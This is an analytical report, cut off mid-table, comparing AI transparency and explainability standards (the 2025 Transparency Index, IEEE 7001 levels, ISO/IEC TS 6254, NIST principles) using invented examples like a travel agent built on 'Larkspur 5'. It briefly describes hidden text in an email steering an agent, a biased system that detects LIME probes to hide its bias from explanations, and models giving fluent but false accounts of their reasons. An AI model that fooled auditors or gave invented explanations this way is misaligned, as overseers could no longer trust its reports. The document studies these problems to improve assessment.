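Developers already publish much more than the template requires. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each about something a company could make public. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Each score is for one flagship model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4, as listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

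The indicators are much more specific than the ISO/IEC definition of transparency. To meet one of them, a company must disclose its five largest sources of licensed training data by volume. Each indicator comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure, so scorers know what to look for and what counts as passing. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, using AI agents to help find information but checking every item themselves.

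The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks. Larkspur 5's five-line document would probably earn one point, for its terms of use. Even the lowest-scoring companies therefore disclose more than the default profile requires.

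The index and the template also cover somewhat different subjects:

| Subject | Base template | Default profile | 2025 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Optional | Optional | Indicators for basic properties and for detailed architecture |
| Sources of training data | Optional | Recommended | Asks for the five largest sources of each main type |
| Energy used in training | No specific field | No specific field | One indicator |
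| Outside evaluation of risks | Optional | Optional | Asks which parties the developer contracted |
| Efforts to make the model explainable | Optional, as part of Design | Optional | No indicator |
| Standing instructions given to a chatbot | Outside the scope | Outside the scope | One indicator |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, no points for basic information about the model. One of the four indicators in this category covers input and output types, size, components and architecture together, so a company that publishes the input types but keeps the size secret can lose the point. The Chamber wanted NIST to leave out some of these same details, which suggests that it would be hard to make them compulsory through a consensus standard.

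Average scores rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The rise was partly because the researchers began asking companies for reports in 2024, and the companies used them to publish new information. The fall is also hard to interpret because in 2025 the researchers changed the indicators, made several harder to satisfy and added new companies.

There is also more direct evidence of a decline in transparency. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Only 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

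The differences between companies suggest that disclosure is largely a choice. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the others for information about the resources behind their models, possibly because business customers ask for documentation before they buy. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba published their models' parameters but still had an average score of only 30. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those that did not, and Wan and colleagues accept that the scores partly reflect the effort companies put in.

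None of the 100 indicators covers why a model gives a particular answer. The closest ones cover its architecture, its training objectives and whether users can see the intermediate text it generates before its final answer.

The index handles accuracy better than the NIST template in one respect. Three of its indicators measure whether the developer has published the code and prompts needed to repeat its tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards. Publication does not prove that the reported scores are right, but it lets outsiders check them. A standard can require developers to publish this material, even though its drafters could never verify the scores themselves.

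Test results can mislead even when other people can reproduce them. A model that trained on the test questions may do well by remembering the answers. No company in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how much its training and test data overlapped. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, asked NIST to cover this overlap in its template, but the July draft has no field specifically for it.

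### Where the model ends

People rarely use a frontier model on its own. A chatbot usually also includes standing instructions from its provider and filters that block some questions or answers, and it may have a search tool or a memory of earlier conversations. Amironesei and Dunietz define the model as its architecture and parameters, so their template does not cover any of these other components.

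They exclude output filters because including them would require a principled reason to leave out the other components, and they have not found one. They also consider documentation of whole systems less mature. NIST originally considered covering systems but dropped the idea because it would bring in design choices, interactions between models and many different uses. It described system documentation as a natural extension once practice improves.

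An invented example shows the drawback of this decision. Two companies build chatbots on Larkspur 5, but only one adds a filter that blocks instructions for making poisons. Both products have the same model documentation, although one is clearly more dangerous. If Larkspur 5's developer ran its safety tests with its own filter switched on, the results may not apply to either product.

The gap is wider for agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks with software tools. An agent that can only read a calendar and one that can transfer money may run on the same model. Their risks differ mainly because of their permissions and whether a person must approve each payment, neither of which is a property of the model's parameters.

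CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that CDT objected to the exclusion of system documentation, arguing that many of the most serious risks arise from interactions between components. CDT had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, and it asked NIST to acknowledge the subject's importance and commit to future work on it. The July draft leaves system documentation to future work but still describes the literature as too thin to standardise.

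A template for entire systems would be hard to write, as NIST says. Even without one, drafters could require a list of every component that can change or block the model's output before it reaches the user, along with the settings used in each reported test. Assessors with access to the product could check this list. The draft already allows developers and profile writers to add fields for this purpose, but does not require them to.

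CDT also asked for clearer treatment of different kinds of training data and of "robustness", which can mean resistance to attacks or steady performance under changed conditions. The July draft addresses both requests. It recommends noting the training stage at which the developer used each dataset, and its optional robustness field covers both meanings. The request about whole systems was harder to meet because it would have changed the document's scope.

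### What a log can record

Documentation describes a model in general, but an accident investigator needs to know what a system did on a particular day. Standards for logging, the automatic recording of events while a system runs, address this need. They apply to whole AI systems, so they can cover the filters and tools that NIST's template leaves out.

The European draft on the subject is prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which JTC 21 sent out for public enquiry in May 2026. It incorporates by reference some or all of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that was then still a final draft. Both texts are for sale, and the free preview of the European draft shows only the headings of its requirements.

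The headings show that CEN-CENELEC start from what a log is for. Providers have to identify events that help people analyse hazardous situations, detect substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale, or supervise it in use. Other clauses cover storage, retention, protection of the logs and privacy. The draft also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, which makes sense because providers can't foresee every hazard.

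For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the headings are more concrete. They cover the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review the results. Drafters can be this specific because they know what such a system does. A general-purpose agent might do tasks as different as booking travel and editing software, so drafters can't list all the important events in advance.

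A log entry itself can be very exact. Suppose a travel company's agent, running on Larkspur 5, reads a customer's email and cancels the wrong hotel booking. A standard could require an entry like this invented one:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:15 |
| Model version | 5.1.0 |
| Input | A copy of the customer's email and the agent's instructions |
| Action | Cancelled booking 4471 |
| Output filter | Did not block the action |
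| Human approval | None |

Two assessors could easily agree on whether the entry is complete, and they could check the hotel's records to see whether the cancellation happened. Each item has a fairly clear test for truth, which many statements about transparency lack.

The six-line entry does not show why the agent cancelled that booking. The agent may have misread a date or confused two customers with the same surname. The email might also have contained hidden text, planted by someone else, that instructed the agent to cancel.

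A good log helps investigators test possible explanations for an agent's mistake. They can run the same version of the model again with the same input, then remove one sentence at a time. If the agent almost always makes the mistake when a certain sentence is included and almost never when it is removed, that sentence probably contributed. Investigators need to repeat each test because the model's output can vary. They also need the exact inputs, the settings and a working copy of the old model, all of which a standard could require providers to keep. Complete inputs often contain personal information, so logs that are more useful to investigators usually carry a greater privacy risk.

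These experiments identify which parts of the input affected the action, but not how the model computed the action from the input. Storing more data does not necessarily explain that computation. A provider could save the text in which the model appears to reason before acting, but that text is another output and may not describe what caused the action. Even if the provider saved every number the model computed during the run, investigators would still need a reliable method for interpreting that record.

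## Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, the *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, sets numbered levels of transparency, which IEEE (2022) describes as measurable and testable. Some of the higher levels require a system to explain why it acted as it did, which a log of its actions may not show.

IEEE authorised the project in December 2016 and approved the standard five years later. The standard covers any system that can make its own decisions in response to input, with varying degrees of human involvement. IEEE gives chatbots as an example and explicitly includes systems that use machine learning and their training data.

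IEEE bases the standard on the principle that people should always be able to find out how a system behaved and why. No frontier model meets this principle today. But a system can't fail the standard by not meeting it, because the principle is in the statement of purpose and uses the word "should", while the binding requirements are in the levels.

### Five groups, five scales

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft of the standard, written by a working group that Winfield chaired. The draft divides stakeholders into users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, so a high level for one group implies nothing about the others. To award a level, an assessor must find that the property it requires is "demonstrably present".

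The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. This definition is much more demanding than the one in ISO/IEC 22989, which mentions neither truth nor causes and does not require anyone to understand the information.

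The wording changed before publication. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, worked from an August 2021 draft and found no significant differences, for their purposes, between it and the published standard. In that version "truthful" replaces "honest", and an added sentence advises against information that is technically true but framed misleadingly. The levels for users also changed:

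| Level | Draft in the 2021 paper, for robots | Later wording, for all systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A user manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Accessible information, including scenarios and the general principles of how the system operates |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
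| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's previous action in displayed or spoken text | A function that gives a brief and immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A function that gives a brief and immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation of the system's behaviour that adapts to the user's needs and context |

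Some of these differences arise because the paper abbreviates the levels and covers only robots. The clearest change is that level 5 now has a definition. Level 4 has become more ambiguous, since "a given situation" could be hypothetical or could have already happened.

The paper's levels for investigators are also meant for robots. The last column gives a possible equivalent of each for an agent built on a language model, such as the travel company's agent that cancelled the wrong hotel booking.

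| Level | Requirement for a robot | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, for playback | A replayable record of the emails and web pages the agent saw |
| 2 | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs | A log, with dates and times, of inputs, instructions and actions |
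| 3 | As level 2, but the log also follows an existing open or industry standard and records high-level decisions | The same, with decisions such as "cancel booking 4471" |
| 4 | As level 3, but the log also records the reasons for those decisions | The same, with the reason for cancelling that booking |
| 5 | As level 4, and the designers give investigators tools to visualise the log | The same |

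These levels are cumulative, so a robot can't reach level 5 without meeting level 4. The levels for users aren't cumulative, so a designer may provide level 2 instead of level 1.

### Specifying and assessing levels

In a System Transparency Specification, one of the standard's two procedures, designers decide which levels a planned system needs for each group. Winfield and colleagues say that an assessment of the system's ethical risks should guide this choice. In one of their examples, a fictional vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals needs level 3 for investigators, but they don't consider levels 4 and 5 essential because the robot has only a few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, an agent that runs on a learned model and can attempt almost any office task would need those levels more than most machines.

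A System Transparency Assessment determines which transparency levels an existing system meets. Winfield and colleagues demonstrate it on RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes, motorised limbs and a chatbot that runs over the internet. An earlier risk assessment had found that a child might believe the toy cares for them, and that nobody could properly investigate an accident without a log. The example assumes the manufacturer has since added a log.

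| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that covers risks such as addiction and hacking, and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | RoboTED announces that it is a robot when it powers up or wakes |
| Certifiers | 2 | A toy safety certificate, and descriptions of the system and how the manufacturer validated it |
| Investigators | 2 | A data logging system |
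| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can consult |

Two assessors could probably agree on most of these results, because the evidence is documents and features they can inspect. None of it shows why the chatbot said a particular thing to a child. In the example, RoboTED does not receive level 3 for users, although a toy with a present-day chatbot would readily answer "why did you just do that?"

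A system complies with the draft if it meets level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a chatbot company could comply by publishing a good user guide. Winfield and colleagues say a claim of compliance alone is misleading and want companies to report the result for every group. A buyer should ask for all five results. Similarly, a buyer of a model documented under NIST's template should ask which profile the developer used.

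### A chatbot and an agent, level by level

**Users.** A company that offers a chatbot on the imaginary model Larkspur 5 could aim for level 1 with a help page that describes typical uses and explains that the model generates text from patterns it learned in training. Assessors may disagree about whether this is enough. When Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design or build algorithmic systems, a software engineer with 30 years' experience said that nobody could say whether a system provides "accessible information" without knowing who the users are and what they need. Level 2 is easy to meet with an interactive tutorial.

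Level 4 is easier to test if "a given situation" includes hypothetical ones. A user could ask the travel agent what it would do if a customer with two bookings asked to cancel "the hotel". An assessor could then put the agent in that situation 100 times and count how often it does what it predicted. The standard would still need a pass mark, and a correct prediction does not show that the agent's stated reasons are right.

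Level 5, the top level, was meant to be the hardest to reach. Of the 32 designers who rated its difficulty for Schor and colleagues in late 2021, 26 called it somewhat or extremely difficult to provide. Language models are especially good at adapting text to a reader, so a model can now produce a running commentary on its work in simple words for a child or technical terms for an engineer. If an assessor checks only that the commentary exists and adapts, Level 5 is one of the easiest levels to reach.

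**The general public.** Level 1 requires that people are unlikely to mistake the system for anything else and that it identifies itself at the start of any interaction. A chatbot on a clearly labelled website passes. The travel agent fails if it emails hotels under the name "Emma" without saying it is an AI system. A separate standard, IEEE 3152 (IEEE, 2024), covers identifying whether a person, a machine or a combination of the two is behind a communication. Higher levels call for warnings and information about the data a system records. The agent's provider could supply these, but it would have to get them to people who never chose to use the agent, such as a hotel clerk whose messages it stores.

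For certifiers, the lower levels require documentation of the system and how its maker tested it. Higher levels may also require source code, everything needed to repeat the tests, and, for learned systems, details of the training data. A developer of closed models could provide all of this confidentially. Developers' public documentation varies widely. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions based on the AI Act, with totals from 18 to 38 out of 42.

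Level 3 for certifiers does not apply well to frontier models. In the vacuum cleaner example, it involves a high-level simulation of the robot. That simulation can leave out most of the machine and still show where it will go, but a program much simpler than a frontier model would probably behave differently from the model in many cases.

The agent's provider can meet levels 1 and 2 for investigators with ordinary software. Meeting level 3 depends on a suitable logging standard and on what counts as a high-level decision. A call to the hotel's booking system is an obvious candidate, but the agent may also have "decided" earlier which of two customers wrote the email, without producing any text about it.

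Level 4, which requires a record of the system's reasons, is harder. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that reasons need recording because data recorders in driverless cars had shown investigators what went wrong, but not why. The travel agent's provider could save the text in which the model appears to reason before it acts. If an assessor accepts that text as the reason for the cancellation, the agent meets level 4, and a simple tool for browsing the log raises it to level 5, the highest. A stricter assessor who wants evidence that the text describes the real cause would give the same agent and log level 3.

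The levels for lawyers and expert witnesses mostly concern the company. In the two worked examples, they cover certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance processes, and complete records of all three. A frontier developer could satisfy them without understanding its model any better.

### "Why did you just do that?"

Level 3 for users is the hardest case. Suppose a customer has two hotels booked for the same Friday and asks an AI travel agent to cancel one, but it cancels the other. The customer asks why, and the agent immediately answers that it chose the more expensive booking. The answer is brief, clear and polite, but it may be false, because the agent could have cancelled that hotel only because it came first in a list.

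The wording of level 3 does not mention truth, but Winfield and colleagues explain that, under the definition of transparency, only information that is neither false nor deceptive can comply. They also say that the requirements are meant to satisfy this definition. Level 3 is therefore better read as ruling out false explanations, however fluent they are.

A careful assessor could still pass the agent. The test is whether the required property is demonstrably present, and a working "why?" button is easy to demonstrate. The level specifies no method for comparing an explanation with what happened inside the system. The definition also requires only information *relevant to* the causes, rather than the causes themselves. An answer that mentions the customer's email is relevant because the email did lead to a cancellation, even if the answer is wrong about why the agent picked that hotel.

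A true explanation can also be selective. The engineer who objected to level 1 imagined a malicious colleague who has three or four reasons for refusing a loan and tells the applicant only the most offensive one. The sentence about misleading framing covers this case, but only as advice.

An assessor can check some parts of an explanation much more easily than others:

- **The function.** Does it exist, and does it respond quickly? Once drafters set a time limit for "immediate", assessors should agree.
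- **Statements about events.** The provider's log can confirm or refute these. In a survey scenario in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), an AI system explains an answer by saying, "I reviewed policy documents and academic literature on AI regulation". If the log of a real system showed no search and no documents in its input, that statement would be false.
- **Statements about reasons.** The log can confirm that the cancelled hotel was more expensive, but not that the price mattered. The assessor could swap the two prices and run the agent again many times. If it kept cancelling the same hotel, price was probably not the reason.

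The last check can test only one claimed reason at a time. Whether models' accounts of themselves are generally true is an empirical question, and the presence of the function is not evidence that they are or aren't.

Asking users whether they found a system transparent wouldn't establish whether its explanations are true. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents a scale for how transparent people perceive a robot to be, covering qualities such as explainability and predictability. The scale can help show whether an explanation is clear, but a convincing false explanation could also score well.

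### Systems with designed decision logic

The drafters arguably had other machines mainly in mind. StandICT.eu's *Autonomous Systems Validation Working Group_P7001* gives the working group's rationale, using the example of a care robot that does something unexpected. Suppose engineers gave such a robot the rule "if the person has not moved for ten minutes, approach and ask if they are well". When the person asks why it came over, a simple program can look up the rule that triggered the movement and put it into words. The explanation comes from the same rule as the action, and an assessor can confirm this by reading the code. For this kind of robot, checking that the explanation function is present and correctly connected largely confirms that its answers are true.

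A language model has no such rule to look up. It produces its explanation the same way as any other text, so the explanation may not be based on what caused the action. The reply explains why the drafters could think it reasonable to test for the presence of a function, but it doesn't justify applying that test to chatbots, which IEEE deliberately put in scope.

The drafters knew about much of this problem. Winfield and colleagues ask whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand its emergent behaviour, as may be true of a neural network. They report disagreement over whether explanations were desirable, since a system's interpretation of events could introduce errors that a plain log would not. They also accept that levels 3 and 4 for users needed techniques that were not yet ready. They still consider learned systems worth assessing, especially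 if the assessment exposes gaps in transparency.

That is a good argument if assessors read the levels strictly. An assessment that awarded an agent levels 1 and 2 for users but withheld level 3 for lack of evidence would give a buyer important information. If assessors accept a fluent answer as enough for level 3, the assessment will hide that lack of evidence from the buyer.

For a learned model, the levels that require documents, notices, event logs or company procedures remain mostly useful. Level 4 for users works as a test of prediction. Levels 3 and 5 for users and level 4 for investigators need a further requirement before assessors can apply them consistently. Drafters could write, for example, "For a random sample of 200 actions, the provider shall change the factor that the system gives as its reason and report how often the action changes." A sector-specific version could set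 the pass mark. The test would catch many invented reasons, though a system could pass by naming one real influence and leaving out a more important one.

### Reception and later IEEE work

Designers were unconvinced by the users' levels even before language models became popular. Schor and colleagues showed each of their 22 interviewees one of levels 1 to 3 in a scenario from the standard, about either credit scoring or video moderation. Only four found the level appropriate, half found it appropriate under certain conditions, and the rest did not. More than half said the levels were not detailed enough to implement. Most interviewees worked in Europe. The study recorded opinions, so it does not show how often trained assessors would disagree.

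More recent work refers to the standard without testing it much. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability* lists it among the technical standards to consider under the UK's AI principles, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a resource for AI audits, cites it. *Standards, frameworks, and legislation for artificial intelligence (AI) transparency* (Lund, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) praises its tiered approach, but merges the five scales into a single ladder and describes the higher levels as mandatory for critical systems. In the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, the scales are separate and a risk assessment guides the choice of level. A buyer who made the same mistake could take "level 4" on the scale for lawyers, which covers company records, as evidence that the system can explain itself.

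The standard remains active, and IEEE's page for it lists no current working group project to revise it or write the sector-specific versions its drafters hoped for. IEEE is developing related standards, including P7022, which is listed in *PARs Under Development* and covers requirements and evaluation criteria for trustworthy generative and agentic AI in businesses. Another project, P8000.1, described in IEEE's *Standard for a Method to Assess the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would grade AI systems on principles that include transparency. IEEE reports that the P8000.1 working group approved a first draft in April 2026. Its drafters will have to decide whether a good transparency grade requires a system's explanations to be true or only requires a working function that produces explanations.

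## Explainability and interpretability in the standards

IEEE 7001 gives credit for a function that explains a system's actions, but it has no test for the quality of the explanations. Several other documents define explainability, but they differ on who has to understand an explanation and whether it has to be true, so the same system can be explainable under one document and not under another.

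### Two definitions from one committee

ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's vocabulary standard, defines an AI system as explainable if it can "express important factors influencing the AI system results" in terms that humans can understand. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) reproduces this wording in its specification *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025). The technology trade association ITI (2022) also uses it, and adds that an explanation should give the reasons for a system's decision without arguing that the decision was the best one.

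SC 42 later defined explainability a second time in TS 6254, a Technical Specification on the topic, as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" (ISO/IEC, 2025).

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the system prints this for the applicant:

| Factor | Contribution to risk score |
|---|---|
| Unsecured debt ratio | +40 |
| Delinquencies, last 24 months | +20 |

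The printout expresses the important factors in a way that a credit analyst can understand. The system therefore arguably meets the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, which doesn't specify which humans must understand them. But the applicant may not know what a delinquency is, or whether 40 is a lot. The system therefore meets the definition in TS 6254 if the "given human audience" is the analyst, but not if it is the applicant.

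A system can also fail the older definition and meet the newer one. Suppose the bank instead tells the applicant, "Your income is below our minimum." The sentence is clear, and under the bank's rules a low income is enough for a refusal. But the model refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode and did not use income, so the system has not expressed an important factor under ISO/IEC 22989.

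The same sentence can meet the definition in TS 6254, because ISO/IEC accept two kinds of reason. A *rationale* identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A *justification* is information "sufficient to choose a given decision", whether or not it actually affected the system. The bank's sentence is a justification. The newer definition is stricter about the audience, but it no longer requires an explanation to identify what actually caused the decision.

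ISO/IEC have a practical reason for this flexibility. People who want a different outcome need to know what they can change, so an explanation for them can focus on those factors and put comprehension and control ahead of "faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system". For example, a bank might advise an applicant who plans to reapply to pay off a credit card, without mentioning the age of their oldest account. An auditor looking for discrimination, however, needs to know whether the applicant's postcode affected the decision. ISO/IEC also list checking that a system made a decision "for the right reasons" among the aims of explainability, and a justification alone cannot achieve that.

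Some people consulted on an early draft wanted the definition to require accuracy. AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* records two proposed definitions. The technical one required a system to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior". The other, for policy use, was broad enough to include documentation and basic training for non-specialists. The published specification has a single definition, which leaves out the word "correctly" and does not cover AI literacy.

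### What, how and why

The standards also disagree about whether interpretability differs from explainability. ISO/IEC TS 6254 uses "explainability" as an umbrella term and notes that some people call the same concept "interpretability". It also defines *intrinsic interpretability*, which a model has if its structure or content represents its decision process in an intelligible way, as a structure of millions of parameters usually does not.

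By that definition, the imaginary frontier model Larkspur 5 is an "opaque box". ISO/IEC distinguish this from a "closed box", a system that gives software access only to its outputs. People call both "black boxes", which hides the difference. If Larkspur 5's developer published its parameters, the model would no longer be a closed box, but it would still be an opaque one.

NIST uses explainability and interpretability for separate properties. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, links transparency to what happened in a system, explainability to how the system made a decision, and interpretability to why it made the decision and what that means for the user. For the refused loan, the answers might be:

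- What happened: the system refused the application on 3 March.
- How: the model combined the applicant's details into a risk score, and the system refuses any score above 70.
- Why: the applicant's debts and missed payments raised the score to 80, which the bank considers too risky for an unsecured loan.

NIST uses "interpretability" for why a system made a decision, while ITI, following ISO/IEC, calls this "explainability." Researchers usually use "interpretability research" to mean the study of a model's internal mechanisms, which NIST puts under "explainability." A buyer who asks for an "interpretable" model could therefore receive either a sentence explaining one decision or a technical study of the model.

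| Document and term | Definition | Who has to understand | Does the wording require actual causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, explainability | Expressing important factors that influence results | "Humans" | Yes, because the factors must influence the results |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability | Enabling an audience to comprehend the reasons for behaviour | A given audience | No, a justification is enough |
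| NIST framework, explainability | "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" | Nobody specified | It requires mechanisms, at no set level of detail |
| NIST framework, interpretability | The meaning of outputs in light of the system's designed purposes | Nobody specified | No |
| ETSI TS 104 224, explicability | "property of an action to be able to be accounted for or understood" | Nobody specified | Unclear |

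The lack of a specified level of detail matters for frontier models. Larkspur 5's developer could truthfully say that the model repeatedly calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. That statement represents a mechanism, but it is equally true of every answer the model gives. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, so assessors could disagree about whether to accept it.

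### Truth and NIST's four principles

An earlier NIST report, IR 8312, is clearer about truth. In it, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose four principles for systems that people intend to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients understand the explanations.
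- Explanation accuracy: an explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Only the explanation accuracy principle addresses whether an explanation is true. Phillips and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy the "explanation" and "meaningful" principles with an intelligible account that does not reflect how it produced the output. They also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. If a clerk types an applicant's debts with an extra zero, the bank's model may wrongly refuse the loan but correctly give the high recorded debts as the reason. This accurate explanation of a bad decision helps the applicant find the mistake.

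Larkspur 5 would meet the first principle by giving any reason for its decision. The second takes more work to assess. Phillips and colleagues describe one test in which people see a system's input and output, then predict what the output would be if the input changed in a particular way. Researchers compare how well people predict with and without the explanation. A bank could ask applicants whether the model would still refuse them if they halved their debts, then run the model to check their answers.

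Frontier models have made the second principle much easier to meet. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could hold a two-way conversation about its explanations, in which the person asks follow-up questions and the machine asks for clarification. Chatbots now do this routinely. They can rephrase an explanation until the user is satisfied, but rephrasing does not make it accurate.

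The principle of knowledge limits fits frontier models poorly. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple and should answer that it found no bird. Larkspur 5's developer designed it to handle almost any text or image, so few requests are clearly out of scope. Assessors would have to rely mainly on the model's confidence, and the principle has no threshold for how much confidence is enough. Phillips and colleagues found too little research on evaluating knowledge limits to review.

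Phillips and colleagues found several tests of explanation accuracy. In one, researchers delete the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important and measure how much the classifier's output changes. But the report sets no pass mark and does not specify which test to use, so two assessors could choose different tests. They defend some flexibility because a short explanation leaves out details that an expert would want. However, a short explanation can still be correct about what it includes, and an assessor can check that part.

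Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on how people explain their own judgements and concluded that these explanations are largely unreliable, so people are not a good benchmark for models. It is reasonable to ask for better evidence about a model's decisions than about a loan officer's, because a bank can run a model on the same case a thousand times with one number changed. It can't test a loan officer this way, because the officer would remember the earlier attempts.

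### How TS 6254 classifies methods

As a Technical Specification, TS 6254 could contain requirements, but ISO/IEC describe its purpose as guidance on choosing and applying methods. The full text is for sale, and the free preview ends early in clause 6 but includes the definitions and all the headings. The headings divide methods for making systems explainable into four families, with a further heading for explaining data.

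The first family, empirical analysis, includes error analysis, datasets designed for analysis, and ablation, which means removing something and measuring the effect. The bank could remove the postcode from 10,000 old applications and rerun its model on them. If 400 decisions changed, the postcode affected 4% of decisions. If none changed, the bank should still check whether another input, such as the distance to the nearest branch, carries much the same information.

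Post hoc methods analyse a model after its developers have trained it. ISO/IEC call an explanation *local* if it describes how the model made a single prediction and *global* if it describes how the model typically works. SHAP, a widely used local method that Phillips and colleagues describe, treats the inputs as players in a game and divides the model's output among them. The bank's printout could have come from a calculation like this one:

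| Debts | Payment history | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 20 |
| Applicant's | Typical | 50 |
| Typical | Applicant's | 30 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 80 |

If the debts change first, they add 30 points (from 20 to 50). If they change after the payment history, they add 50 (from 30 to 80). SHAP takes the average, which is 40. The payment history adds 10 points if it changes first and 30 if it changes second, for an average of 20. The two averages add up to the whole 60-point difference between the applicant and a typical person. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every order in which they could change.

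The arithmetic is exact, but the result depends on the starting point. An assessor who starts from a typical *successful* applicant may get different numbers from the same model. The averages also do not show that high debts count for more when the applicant has missed payments. A standard could fix the starting point, and then two assessors should agree on the weights.

Global post hoc methods include partial dependence plots. To make one, the bank could set every applicant's debt ratio to 10%, record the average risk score, and repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on. The curve shows how the score tends to change with the debt ratio, but it is little help in explaining any one applicant's score.

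Post hoc explanations can also be manipulated. LIME, another local method, sends the model many inputs similar to the one being explained and fits a simple model to the outputs. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack in which a biased system detects these artificial inputs and applies a different rule to them, so the explanation hides the bias that real customers face.

The third family consists of inherently interpretable components, such as decision trees. A tree might check whether an applicant's debts exceed 40% of income and, if so, whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, and refuse the applicant if both are true. Anyone can follow this path, which is the actual decision process. Researchers disagree about whether such models have to be less accurate than opaque ones. Phillips and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues that they often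 don't, and that people should use opaque models for high-stakes decisions only when no interpretable model is as accurate.

In the remaining family, architecture- and task-driven methods, developers design the system or its task to produce explanatory output. Under the heading "Rationale generation as auxiliary output", for example, a developer could train the bank's model to write a sentence of reasons with each decision. Despite the heading, that sentence may not be a rationale as ISO/IEC define one, because the reasons in it may not have affected the decision.

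ISO/IEC also define something close to a metric, *behavioural accuracy*, which is how well the outcomes an explanation predicts match the system's actual decisions. If the explanation "the lending system refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income" correctly predicts 950 of 1,000 decisions, its behavioural accuracy could be given as 95%. The definition sets no minimum, and a high figure does not prove that the explanation identifies the right cause. If people in certain postcodes usually have high debts, the debt rule could predict most decisions of a model that uses only postcodes.

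### Which methods suit a frontier model?

Empirical analysis carries over best, because anyone who can send Larkspur 5 questions can analyse its errors or remove part of a prompt and compare the answers. Removing parts of the model itself requires access to its internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

SHAP is much harder to apply. An exact calculation requires running the model on every combination of inputs. That takes four runs for two inputs, about a billion for 30, and about 10^301 for a 1,000-word email if each word is an input. In practice, analysts have to estimate the values from a sample of combinations or group the words together. They also have to choose what to explain, since a reply is a long text rather than a single score. An email with half its words missing may also be gibberish unlike anything the model receives in normal use. Two assessors could reasonably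 make different choices on all of these points and get different explanations.

Larkspur 5 isn't inherently interpretable, but a system can combine it with a component that is. The bank could use Larkspur 5 to extract the income and debts from an applicant's documents, and a decision tree to decide whether to approve the loan. Staff could then see exactly why the tree refused a loan. They still might not know why Larkspur 5 misread a payslip, but they could check its figures against the original. For a bank, this may be more useful than a sophisticated explanation of an opaque decision.

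Many frontier models write out reasoning before they answer. Three of the architecture- and task-driven headings come close to this practice, and if they have their usual research meanings, they involve quite different claims:

| Heading | Usual meaning | Link between the text and the decision |
|---|---|---|
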